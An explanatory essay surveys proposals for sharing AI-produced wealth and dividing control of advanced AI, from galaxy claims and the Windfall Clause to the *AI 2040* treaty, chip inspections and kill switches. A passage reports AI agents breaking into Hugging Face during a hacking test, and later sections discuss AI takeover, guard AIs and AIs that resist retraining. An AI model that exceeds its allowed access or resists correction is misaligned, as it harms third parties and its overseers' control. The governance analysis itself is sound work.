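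Yudkowsky wanted an AI guided by a prediction of what much wiser people would want to stop things more readily than it started them, because such a prediction is likely to be wrong in detail. He also advised people to take things slowly after the singularity. He expected the AI to give humanity emergency help and "a breathing space to grow up", and then to hand decisions over to ordinary voting as people became able to handle it. The handover also depends on maturity, but each person's own wish to be better sets the standard, and the programmers get no larger say than anyone else. *What I Think, If Not Why* later repeats that programmers should not simply build in whatever they favour, such as libertarianism or socialism.

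The scheme does not guarantee a kind result. Yudkowsky accepted that 80% of humanity might want to disenfranchise the other 20%, even after extrapolation. He refused to rule this out with a bill of rights, because he expected to get at least three rights in ten wrong. He suggested a "Last Judge" as a safeguard, a person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or switch the system off. The judge would have to tell a moral disaster from moral progress that merely looks shocking, as the present would to many people from 1800.

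The programmers also couldn't count on being allowed to carry out the plan. *SIAI CV critique* predicts that the United States government would take over any small group close to building such a machine, because it would recognize the implications for national security. The officials in charge might then have their own ideas about whose wishes to extrapolate. Yudkowsky himself now calls for a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, according to *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), whose author heard him present the Sysop in about 2001.

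## Ways of dividing wealth and resources over time

People who owned enough to pay for transhuman powers could get them without passing a ruler's test or depending on a ruler's kindness. Several writers have therefore proposed ways to give everyone a share of the wealth that AI produces, or of the resources it makes available. Everyone could get their whole share at once, or in instalments over centuries. A long timetable allows time to correct mistakes, but it also lets the first owners get ahead of everyone else.

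The most ambitious of these plans is in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026). The group of forecasters, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, calls its scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In the meantime, AIs about as capable as the best human experts take over most office work, and people receive a "citizen's dividend". According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the dividend is tied to the supply of computing power and rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices, so most people could buy a great deal of medicine.

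The scenario also covers who would own the rest of the universe. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, says the team took this discussion out of the main text because they worried that galaxy auctions would put off policymakers in Washington. It is now in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance.

Under this plan, people in general receive claims on distant resources. With about ten billion people, an equal share of everything within reach would be something like one galaxy each. Some rules would apply everywhere, including bans on slavery and torture. People could sell their claims for assets on Earth, and in the epilogue some buy up other people's galaxies. The authors acknowledge that those who were rich when AI arrived therefore end up with much more of the universe than everyone else.

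The supplement suggests some possible restraints. People might have to wait before they could sell, though the supplement describes this as somewhat paternalistic. Resources might also be divided in stages, with 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on. If each later date were ten times as far away as the one before, the last 10% would be divided in ten billion years. Another idea is to reserve 10% for people who behaved altruistically.

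### A galaxy each, and an underclass

A critic on LessWrong replied in July 2026 that this future would be far better than the one we should expect, but that its permanent underclass would still be unacceptable. The wealthy end up owning so much because the plan lets people sell their claims, and the plan could have used a different rule.

The critic mainly argues that these resources can extend life as well as provide luxury. A mansion's hundredth room adds little to its owner's happiness, but a mind needs energy for every year it runs, so someone with a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as someone with one.

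A human body runs on about 100 watts. If someone could store all the light that the stars of one large galaxy will ever give off, that energy would power their body for more than 10⁴⁵ years. This person would hardly be poor, and for the first trillion years they and someone who owned far more would both be alive and well. The inequality would matter sooner to people who wanted enormous minds or a great many descendants, because these could use up a galaxy's energy much faster.

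The critic also points out that people in rich countries still die of homelessness or a lack of medicine, even though their societies are far richer than any in the past. Politicians might drop the condition that the underclass must be rich by today's standards and keep only the idea that an underclass is acceptable.

The most practical objection is that people who expect their wealth at the arrival of AI to permanently determine their position have a reason to take reckless bets now and to fight safety rules that might delay their gains. According to the scenario, dividing resources by bargaining power carries a similar danger. The critic doubts that the reward for altruists would help much, because people would learn to look altruistic.

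The size of the underclass would depend on how many people sold their claims. If the world's richest people offered $200 trillion for eight billion claims, each seller would get $25,000, the same as one year's dividend in 2033. The AI Futures Project expects world output to grow about 200-fold in the 2030s. If the buyers' wealth grew as much, they could offer $5 million per claim, or about three years of the 2035 dividend. Many people would probably refuse to sell a galaxy for that. But some wouldn't care about a place they would never see, and a buyer could own a thousand galaxies by buying the claims of 999 such people.

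All this assumes that property rights would survive the singularity. The critic accepts this assumption for the sake of argument, but *on owning galaxies* rejects it, as do Yudkowsky and Habryka.

### What happened to Russia's vouchers

The critic compares sellable claims to the vouchers Russians received after the Soviet Union collapsed. In the critic's account, ordinary people got shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and a few owners took control within a decade. Control did become very concentrated, but cheap sales were only one cause.

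From October 1992 the Russian government gave nearly every citizen a voucher, which they could exchange for shares, put into an investment fund or sell. In *Privatizing Russia* (1995), Maxim Boycko, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny calculated that, at voucher auction prices, all of Russian industry was worth less than $12 billion, about as much as one large American food company. People who sold their vouchers at those prices received very little money for a valuable stake in the country's industry.

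But the programme also let workers and managers buy a majority of their own company's shares on favourable terms, and most companies chose this option. Managers often controlled how the workers voted. In *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* (2000), Bernard Black, Reinier Kraakman and Anna Tarassova describe how the people in control then took the companies' profits and assets for themselves. This could leave shareholders who had never sold their shares with almost nothing. In 1995 the government also used rigged auctions, separate from the voucher system, to hand a few bankers large stakes in several oil and metal companies.

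Czechs had a similar experience. They put most of their vouchers into investment funds, and some of the managers looted the companies the funds owned.

A ban on selling would have protected Russians from bad bargains but not from dishonest managers. A ban on selling galaxies would have the same limit, because hardly any owner could run a galaxy in person, and whoever ran it for them might keep most of what it produced.

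### Shares that nobody can sell

The critic's first remedy is to ban people from selling their share, borrowing against it or leasing it out for a thousand years. Americans, for example, already can't sign over their future Social Security benefits, and nobody can legally sell themselves into slavery.

American law has tried both a waiting period and a longer ban on sales of Native American property. From 1887 the government divided much of the tribes' land into individual plots, which it generally held in trust for 25 years so the owners couldn't sell. In 1906 Congress let officials end the wait early for owners they judged competent. By 1934 about 27 million acres of these plots had passed out of Native ownership, and the government had disposed of even more tribal land as "surplus". The waiting period hadn't protected owners from poverty, property taxes or fraud once they could sell.

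Congress did better in 1971, when it settled Alaska Natives' land claims by giving 44 million acres and almost $1 billion to new corporations that they would own. Most eligible people received 100 shares, which they couldn't sell for twenty years. Before the ban expired, Congress extended it until a corporation's shareholders voted to lift it, and the corporations have generally kept it. Some have done badly as businesses, but outsiders haven't bought them up. A ban that ends only if the owners vote to lift it seems safer than one that expires on a fixed date, because an owner who needs money can't lift it alone.

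A ban also prevents trades that would help both sides. A dying person might sensibly trade a galaxy for a treatment they need this week. The critic expects nearly everyone to find some use for their share, such as having machines mine it and send the output home. People could sell that output and keep the share itself, so they would lose only a year's income in a bad bargain.

### Later tranches and the head start

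The critic's other remedy is to leave most resources without an owner for now. People would first divide everything within 1,000 light-years, perhaps in line with existing wealth if politics required it. They would decide later about each further shell 1,000 light-years thick. If stars filled space evenly, the first of these shells would hold seven times as many stars as the initial region, and the second 19 times as many. Our galaxy is a fairly thin disc, so the real figures would be closer to three and five. Either way, the first division would give away only a small part of the total, and people could fix its mistakes in the next one.

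People would lose little by waiting for distant resources, since nobody could reach a star 1,000 light-years away in less than 1,000 years. The larger problem is what the first recipients do in the meantime.

Suppose people divide 10 units out of 100 now and leave the other 90 untouched in a reserve. If the first owners' holdings grow by 5% a year, they will increase from 10 units to about 1,315 in a century. The next recipients then get 10 units, which is less than 1% of what the first owners have. The first owners' holdings exceed the whole reserve after about 45 years, and by then they may be strong enough to take it.

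| Growth of the first owners' holdings | Multiplied in a century by | Time until they exceed the 90 units in reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 7 | 111 years |
| 5% a year | 131 | 45 years |
| 10% a year | 13,781 | 23 years |
| 100% a year | 10³⁰ | 3.2 years |

The last row is closest to *AI 2040*, where, according to Rodriguez and Cox, the economy would roughly double every year even with the slowdown. That growth could not last a century. If humanity's energy use doubled every year, it would reach the Sun's whole output in about 44 years. At 5% growth a year, it would take about 630 years. After that, the first owners could use more energy only by expanding to other stars, including those reserved for other people. They would then have the strongest reason to break the agreement and the greatest ability to do so.

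Reserves in the solar system are in more danger than distant galaxies. *how to make the future better* warns that a country or company with a temporary technological lead could make its superiority permanent by taking unowned resources there. Equal initial shares wouldn't prevent this if some owners grew faster than others. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, one country grows by 150% a year and another by 100%, and after ten years the first is about nine times as large.

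The reserve could keep up if somebody invested it. If its 90 units also grew by 5% a year, it would stay nine times as large as the first tranche. But this would bring back the commitment problem, because whoever managed the reserve would control 90% of all wealth for generations and could refuse to hand it over when it was due. Several independent managers would be safer than one, though they might still cooperate to keep what they held.

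Later recipients could instead get a fixed percentage of everything that exists on the release date, including what the first owners have built. They would no longer fall behind while they waited, but the plan would become a large tax on the first owners, who would have a century to organise against it.

The critic suggests that "some future competition or civic process" could allocate the later shells. A competition would favour early owners who had used their first share to enlarge their minds. The critic admits that later rounds would need some adjustment for this, which would be hard to design when the contestants were more intelligent than the people running the competition. A lottery would be simpler, because a larger mind would not improve anyone's chance of winning.

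### Copies and children

One reader objected that people could break a scheme like this by copying themselves. If every person gets an equal share of a later tranche, anyone can get more by creating people who will do what their creator wants. An upload that doubled its copies every day would have more than eight billion after 33 days.

The critic responds that all copies of someone should count as one person. Each of a thousand copies would then get a thousandth of a share, so nobody would gain by making them. The rule is harder to defend once the copies have lived apart for centuries and become different people.

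It also doesn't cover children. A family that doubled in size every 30 years would grow more than eight-billion-fold in a thousand years, so a tranche due then would reward large families almost as much as one due next month would reward copying. The critic replies that forcing children to share their parents' aims would violate the children's rights. But parents can influence children without force, and a large family needn't agree about everything to gain from its size. Trammell and Patel expect a similar result if governments cap inequality, since the future could then belong to the people with the highest birthrates.

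Fixing the list of recipients on one date would remove the reward for having children, but people born later would depend on what their relatives chose to give them. Under the Alaska settlement, for example, children born after the 1971 law received no shares of their own, and only some of the corporations later voted to give them any.

A better rule might require anyone who makes a new person, by birth or by copying, to give that person a minimum share out of their own. Then nobody would profit from copying, and every new person would start with something. But someone who had already lost most of their share might not be allowed to have children unless the public paid the minimum. Enforcing the rule would also require some way to find secret copies.

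### Guarding what nobody owns yet

Suppose a spacecraft leaves today at 90% of the speed of light to seize a reserved star 1,000 light-years away. It arrives in about 1,111 years. If the rightful owner receives the star in a century and immediately sends an equally fast ship, that ship arrives a hundred years after the thief. News of the thief's arrival takes another thousand years to reach Earth. Punishing thieves afterwards would hardly protect owners, so the rules would have to stop the first ship from leaving or control what it did on arrival.

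The supplement to *AI 2040* suggests that every ship sent to settle another star could carry a superintelligent guard that prevents the colony from taking what belongs to others. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops this idea. Each guard would keep a decisive lead over its colony and let new ships leave only if they carried a copy of it. To do this, it might have to monitor every large factory and any new superintelligence. Otherwise, it would let the colonists govern themselves.

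Forethought acknowledges that a bad rule might last forever, and that a fault shared by every guard would endanger every colony. Building guards to different designs would make a shared fault less likely but increase the chance that at least one was faulty. Forethought would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the guards would enforce only a narrow set of rules.

The guards would also have to accept changes to those rules from legitimate authorities, for example after a universal vote. The first owners could then campaign for a change that gave them a tranche reserved for the distant future, and many of the people who would lose by it wouldn't have been born yet. But if the guards refused all changes, nobody could correct an unfair timetable.

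### Designs for the nearer term

Other proposals start with today's companies and governments. *The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. In an illustrative version, a company pays nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% above that. If world output were $100 trillion, a company with a profit of $100 billion would owe nothing, and one with $5 trillion would owe $809 billion, or about 16%.

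Signing such a promise costs a company little while huge profits are still unlikely, but the company will want to get out of it if it makes those profits. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore wanted a legally binding contract. The contract would work as long as courts could still make the company pay.

Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes leaving the development of advanced AI to private companies, under government regulation, and letting people all over the world buy shares in them. Existing company law would protect the shareholders, so nobody would have to invent a new international institution. However, people who own nothing would get no shares unless a government or charity bought some for them.

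In *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and other firms and could pay the returns to every citizen. It did not specify how much AI companies would contribute. If the fund owned a tenth of all American capital, and capital earned a third of today's output of about $30 trillion, each of 340 million people would get about $2,900 a year. If output grew 200-fold and capital earned 80% of it, the same stake would pay each person about $1.4 million a year. The fund would have to buy or receive its tenth before the boom, while the shares were still affordable.

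Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has also suggested *universal basic compute*. In a 2024 podcast he imagined that everyone might get a slice of a future model's computing power, which they could use, sell or give away. Someone who sold this year's slice would still get next year's, so this would be safer than being able to sell a galaxy. But people would still have access without control, since somebody else would own the machines.

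Trammell and Patel would focus their progressive capital tax on large inheritances and top up small ones, perhaps with a payment to every baby. They think taxing inheritances would reduce saving by less than other capital taxes do, because people tend to care less about their heirs' money than their own. Governments could also make the rich spend a minimum percentage of their wealth each year, to keep the fortunes of the most patient investors from outgrowing everyone else's. Taxing only land and other natural resources would raise too little, because their owners receive such a small share of world income.

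| Design | When payment starts | Who pays | Who receives | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Profits pass a set share of world output | The AI company | Causes that benefit people in general | Courts, under a contract |
| Open global investment | The company distributes profits | The AI company | Its shareholders | Courts and regulators, under company law |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | The fund earns returns | Firms the fund invests in | Every citizen | The government that creates it |
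| Universal basic compute | Machines are available | Owners of the machines, or a government | Everyone | Undecided |
| Global capital tax | Someone owns enough capital | Owners of capital | The public | Governments acting together |

By the end of 2025, no leading AI company had publicly signed a Windfall Clause. OpenAI once had a related rule, which capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and gave anything above that to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025, before the cap had reduced any investor's returns, and the nonprofit kept a stake of about 26%. That stake may end up worth more than the old promise, but the change shows how easily a company can renegotiate such a commitment.

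Parts of the other designs already exist. Anyone with a brokerage account can buy shares in Alphabet or Microsoft, though not in every leading AI company. Alaska has run a public wealth fund on oil money since 1976 and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that the payment depends on the legislature's annual budget. The state constitution protects the fund's capital but doesn't guarantee the dividend. A 2025 US law gives each American child born from 2025 to 2028 $1,000 in an investment account. Estonia began giving secondary-school students AI chatbots in 2025, though this is much less than a share of computing power they could sell.

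No global tax on capital exists. Norway, Spain and Switzerland tax wealth, but several other European countries have dropped similar taxes since 1990. The closest thing to a worldwide agreement is a 15% minimum tax on the profits of large multinationals, which more than 130 countries and territories accepted in 2021. In January 2026 the participants agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main rules.

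Taxes could become even harder to enforce. Trammell and Patel note that today's tax havens stay small because a country's output depends on its people, so larger countries can punish them. If machines did the work, a haven that attracted enough capital could outgrow the rest of the world combined and threaten any country that tried to sanction it. Owners might also move their machines into international waters or space, where no government currently collects taxes.

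## Ways of keeping control of the AI divided

A dividend or a claim to a galaxy is worth something only while somebody enforces it. A group that controls the only superintelligence can cancel everyone else's share, and nobody will be strong enough to stop that group. Some writers therefore want to divide control of advanced AI before anyone builds a superintelligence, while the groups that would share control still need one another.

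Forethought's *how to make the future better* argues that a company or country with the first superintelligence might become something like a world government without planning to. Its leaders would have to decide whose orders the AI follows, and the obvious choice is their own governing board. They might later give power back, for example by publishing the model, but only if they chose to.

As Bostrom suggested, people have more reason to agree on sharing before anyone has won. The Forethought essay compares a guaranteed 80% of a very large pie with an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. Both give the same share on average, so anyone who dislikes risk would prefer the guarantee.

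We can judge any plan for dividing control by four questions. Could one party still stop a transhuman power from reaching everyone else? Would the others notice cheating in time to respond? Would the plan survive a change of leaders? Could people correct its rules? The last two are hard to combine, because rules that are easy to amend are also easy for a new leader to scrap.

How a plan divides control also affects how easily a treatment can be blocked. Suppose five parties each have an independent 10% chance of wanting to block it. If all five have to approve the treatment, there is a 41% chance that at least one blocks it. If any of them can supply it alone, it is blocked only if all five refuse, which has a 1 in 100,000 chance. So rejuvenation would spread most reliably with many independent suppliers, but the best protection against a coup is an AI that acts only when many parties agree.

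### The agreement in *AI 2040*

The most detailed plan is the treaty that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 in the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*. The American and Chinese governments declare their data centres, stop all new AI training and negotiate for a long time. Training then resumes under "total research transparency". *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* explains that the leading companies publish their algorithms and give others access to their models, but don't release the parameters.

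Each government regulates its own companies while the other governments monitor it. Together they set a ceiling on how capable AI may be, and they raise it until the mid-2030s, when AI is about as good as the best human experts. Researchers then use that AI to work out how to make a superintelligence safe. If they haven't succeeded by 2040, the pause at that level can continue.

The delay is also meant to spread power. Companies that are behind can catch up, because the leaders publish their methods and have to wait at the ceiling. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of his interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo expects AI to become an ordinary commodity, with many similar products that carry something like the ingredient label on food. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson gives the scenario's figures for ownership of the world's AI computing power.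 The American share falls from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20% and everyone else's from 12% to 45%.

### What inspectors could see

Inspectors would first have to find the chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors could follow new ones from the factory. Customer records would lead them to most existing chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, *Plan A* estimates that governments could track down 98.5% of these. *Additional research for Plan A* quotes an estimate that China could secretly divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power if it began a year before the deal. *Plan A* expects a secret project of that size to need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion.

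Inspectors would also have to know what the declared chips were doing. Racks of chips training a large model exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas racks answering users mostly send out text. If a device limited each rack to 10 megabytes a second, a full update to a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take about 28 hours to leave the rack. Researchers are developing ways to train with much less communication, so the limit might slow cheating by less than this.

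Inspectors could also rerun a random sample of the work. If they checked 1% of it, they would have a 95% chance of catching someone who had falsified 300 results. The equipment for all this doesn't exist yet, and Scott Alexander thinks it would take one or two years to develop.

### If the agreement broke down

Companies would keep building data centres during the delay, so if the agreement collapsed, the race would restart with far more computing power than before. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a remedy called "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country would also control kill switches for the other's chips. If either side cheated, both would lose their new machines, and the world would return roughly to where it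 was before the deal.

Davidson sympathises with the plan but doubts that this threat would work. By the plan's figures, computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year before the deal would take two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040. If inspectors needed three days to confirm a violation, they could easily be too late.

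Recent experience isn't encouraging. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI says it learned only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. At Davidson's pace for 2040, twelve intelligence explosions could have taken place in the seven days between the end of the attack and that discovery.

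A government that noticed in time might still not use the switch. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or it could join the race. An attack would also have to destroy the chip factories and robots that could quickly rebuild the data centres, and both countries would lose most of their economies. The fear of retaliation that prevents nuclear attacks would here discourage China from punishing the United States for cheating.

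Davidson suggests that very reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but people might be unable to stop an attack triggered by a false alarm.

He leans towards freezing the number of chips at first and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if that turned out to be safer, but they would be very reluctant to demolish existing data centres. The main drawback is that large models are probably easier to keep safe if researchers can read their reasoning, and more chips would let researchers use such models for longer. New software also leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do.

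Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, would go further. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), they propose that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the size of training runs and ban dangerous research until AI development can proceed safely. People could keep using today's useful AI. The AI Futures Project takes this option seriously but thinks a complete halt could plausibly collapse within a decade or so and start another dangerous race.

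### New leaders and disputed rules

Agreements between rivals often fail when politics changes. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for about thirty years, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran little more than two years after it took effect. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can help show whether a state has broken a promise, but can't give the state a reason to keep it as leaders and relative power change. *AI 2040* itself gives something like its plan only a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does happen.

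The plan includes little detail on how governments would settle disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job. American regulators want to ban it, but Chinese regulators don't. The American president and Xi Jinping threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that also binds the United States.

In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic of the AI Futures Project objects that agreements normally exist to replace this kind of bargaining. The critic argues that two countries would surely want to know what the lesser responses were before giving each other the ability to wreck their economies. The critic adds that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts might disagree about whether an AI experiment was dangerous. One of the authors replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present one, and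 that they would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed it.

The loose arrangement is at least easy to correct, but only for countries with bargaining power. Alexander describes the others as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They get data centres, access to the AI and a share of the wealth, and in return they follow rules they can't easily change.

The critic also worries about surveillance. Inspectors would be able to read most of what goes in and out of the data centres, to check that companies aren't training forbidden models. The critic says firm guarantees of privacy would cover only 100,000 chips, out of a limit of 100 billion. A government could use the rest to watch its opponents, who would need AI to organise a campaign or run a business. The author answered that the plan would still work with much more private use, and that they expect surveillance to be worse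 without the plan.

### Chips, customers and joint projects

One of the less sweeping proposals in Forethought's essay is to spread chip production and data centres among democracies. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan already supply essential parts of the chip industry. Factories and the machines inside them take years to build, so these countries could bargain with the leading AI power early in an intelligence explosion. They would have more bargaining power if they had more data centres and more factories for the most advanced chips.

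A supplier has influence because it can refuse to sell. The Netherlands, for example, could slow everyone's access to new chips by stopping exports of the lithography machines that the best chip factories use. But it couldn't switch off chips that were already running, and it would lose its influence once the leader's robots could build equivalent machines. Small countries would therefore have to obtain guarantees of access early.

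Wide access to the best models would also make it harder for one company to get far ahead. Kokotajlo complains that AI companies are automating their own jobs first, when it would be much better for the world if they automated them last. His team suggests limiting how companies use their chips, for instance by requiring them to use 80% to serve customers, leaving 20% for research. Forethought wants armed forces to buy AI from several providers, and citizens to have superintelligent AI advisers that can help them protect democracy.

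None of this guarantees that access will continue. Customers who use a model on the company's computers can lose it overnight. They could keep an open-weight model, but anyone with a copy can remove its safeguards, and the danger grows as more people have copies.

Several countries could instead jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Forethought's model is Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Its founders signed only interim agreements in 1964, which made it easier for countries other than the United States to join. Talks on permanent agreements began in 1969, and these came into force in 1973. The United States started with about 61% of the votes, but the other members corrected this imbalance through the permanent agreements, which capped any member's share at 40%.

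A superintelligence would be much more tempting to seize than a satellite network. The country that hosted it could send soldiers into the data centre and ignore the vote. Members could make this harder by placing the machines in several countries, or by building chips that need regular permission from several members to keep running. But any member could then threaten to withhold permission, so the project would need rules for when a refusal counted.

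Forethought thinks a joint project with China looks extremely unlikely in the current political climate, although enemies have become partners before, as Egypt and Israel did in the late 1970s. A project among democracies might be easier to start, but it could leave China with the same fear of domination that drives the race.

The essay also recommends that new institutions expire unless their members renew them, perhaps after 20 years or after the AI has done a fixed amount of computation. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should lapse after 19 years. The effect of an expiry date depends on who would be strongest without the institution. A host that could run the superintelligence alone would gain by blocking renewal. Members might do better to keep the old protections in force until they agreed on new ones.

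### AI that refuses to help seize power

In its essay, Forethought warns that an AI-enabled coup would need few human helpers, so it wants the AI systems themselves to follow the law and refuse to help. Companies would test whether the systems do this and limit even senior executives' access to them.

An AI's refusal is useful only if the person giving the order can't retrain it. An owner who controls the parameters could train a more obedient copy, so somebody else has to be able to see what the owner is doing. This is one of Kokotajlo's main arguments for transparency. He says that if a company has a giant army of AIs, people deserve to know exactly what values it is putting into them.

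Such an AI should keep refusing when a new president or chief executive takes over, but it would need some way to recognise a lawful order. After a disputed election, both candidates could claim the office, and whichever side the AI obeyed would probably win. In *AI 2040*, governments eventually hand their nuclear weapons to AI systems they trust, so that a leader who attempts a coup can't use them. People still make ordinary policy. But if the AI systems were wrong about what counts as a coup, people might find it very hard to take the weapons back.

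This safeguard also wouldn't guarantee access to transhuman powers. A lawful government could refuse to license rejuvenation or reserve mind enhancement for its own officials, and an AI that obeyed the law might help enforce the decision.

### What companies and governments had agreed by late 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for AI companies to embed outside evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others followed. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. Such evaluators could see models before release and might notice if a company was using a much better private model to build its successor. METR has already seen some of Anthropic's private work, but only by invitation.

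On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. He said he would name someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he picked Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported.

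Neither commitment divides control. An evaluator or auditor can tell the board that something is wrong, and perhaps the public if the contract allows it, but the company still owns the model and could end the arrangement, as OpenAI ended its cap on investors' returns. An auditor who checks whether a company follows its own rules also might not examine who benefits from them.

In September, the United States and China also announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue about superintelligence. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the two countries' AI dialogue to develop joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance. That would be a very small first step towards the treaty in *AI 2040*.

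| Arrangement | Can one party halt access? | Would others notice cheating in time? | Would it survive new leaders? | Can people correct the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2040* treaty | Less easily as more companies catch up, but either power could destroy much of the computing supply | Probably if cheating takes years, perhaps not if it takes days | Doubtful | Yes, if the strongest countries agree |
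| Chip supply spread among democracies | A key supplier could halt new chips | Yes, since new factories are hard to hide | Fairly likely, until the leader can replace its suppliers | Through trade negotiations |
| Joint AGI project | Yes, if the host can seize it | Likely, if members' staff work inside | Only if leaving is costly | Yes, by vote or at renewal |
| AI that refuses to aid a coup | Yes, by lawful means | Only if outsiders can inspect its training | Yes, unless someone retrains it | Hard if it also resists retraining |
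| Embedded evaluators and the accord | Yes | Perhaps, if evaluators see everything | Not reliably | Yes, but the companies can also weaken them |

### Would dividing control make things worse?

More independent developers could mean a longer and more desperate race, because each would fear that another was about to win. Forethought's essay accepts that the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each is tempted to speed up no matter what the other does. But it argues that they would face this choice repeatedly, and that each would probably find out through spying when the other sped up. If each could respond in the next round, both might prefer to go slowly. Their leaders are already at the top and have little reason to gamble on a new world order. This argument is strong if an explosion takes years, but much weaker at the speeds Davidson fears, because a country might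 not have a chance to respond.

It is also unclear whether China would want a deal. The critic of *AI 2040* puts the American lead in AI at perhaps eight months, and points out that China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. A confident Chinese government might not believe it needed rescuing. The author who replied said that whichever country was falling behind would have more reason to agree, so if China caught up, the United States might want a deal more than China did.

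Davidson worries, by contrast, that a treaty would help China too much. China would gain chips and published algorithms, and could win the AI race if the agreement failed, perhaps leaving one dictator in charge of the world. He still thinks the plan would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more than it would increase the risk of such a dictatorship.

Published research could also help people who haven't signed any agreement. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement expects researchers to find an algorithm so efficient that a superintelligence could run on modest hardware, which would make inspections of large data centres almost useless. The commenter wants to restrict advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearance. They also want Chinese and American officials to work in each other's laboratories.

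Another commenter replied that both governments would then know about the algorithm and could each run it in secret. Kokotajlo added that restrictions on what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the dangers. Which side is right depends partly on how much computing power a superintelligence needs. If it needs a city-sized data centre, governments can publish a good deal and still control who builds one. If it needs only a few ordinary computers, secrecy would only delay others from building one, and the few people who knew the secret would have an enormous advantage over everyone else.

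The parties might also collude. A commenter on the critic's essay argues that, for any plan that divides power, the companies and governments in charge would prefer a similar plan without the protections for outsiders. For example, they could keep the inspections that protect them from one another and drop the privacy rules that protect everyone else. The commenter thinks an alert public could prevent this by judging politicians on it, but is very pessimistic about whether voters would do so.

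Kokotajlo's team expects that transparency and having leading companies in many countries would make such abuses harder. These safeguards should work fairly well for rejuvenation, because a single company or government could treat the people the others had turned away. They would work less well for command of a superintelligence because, as with nuclear weapons, letting in a newcomer would dilute the power of every existing holder.
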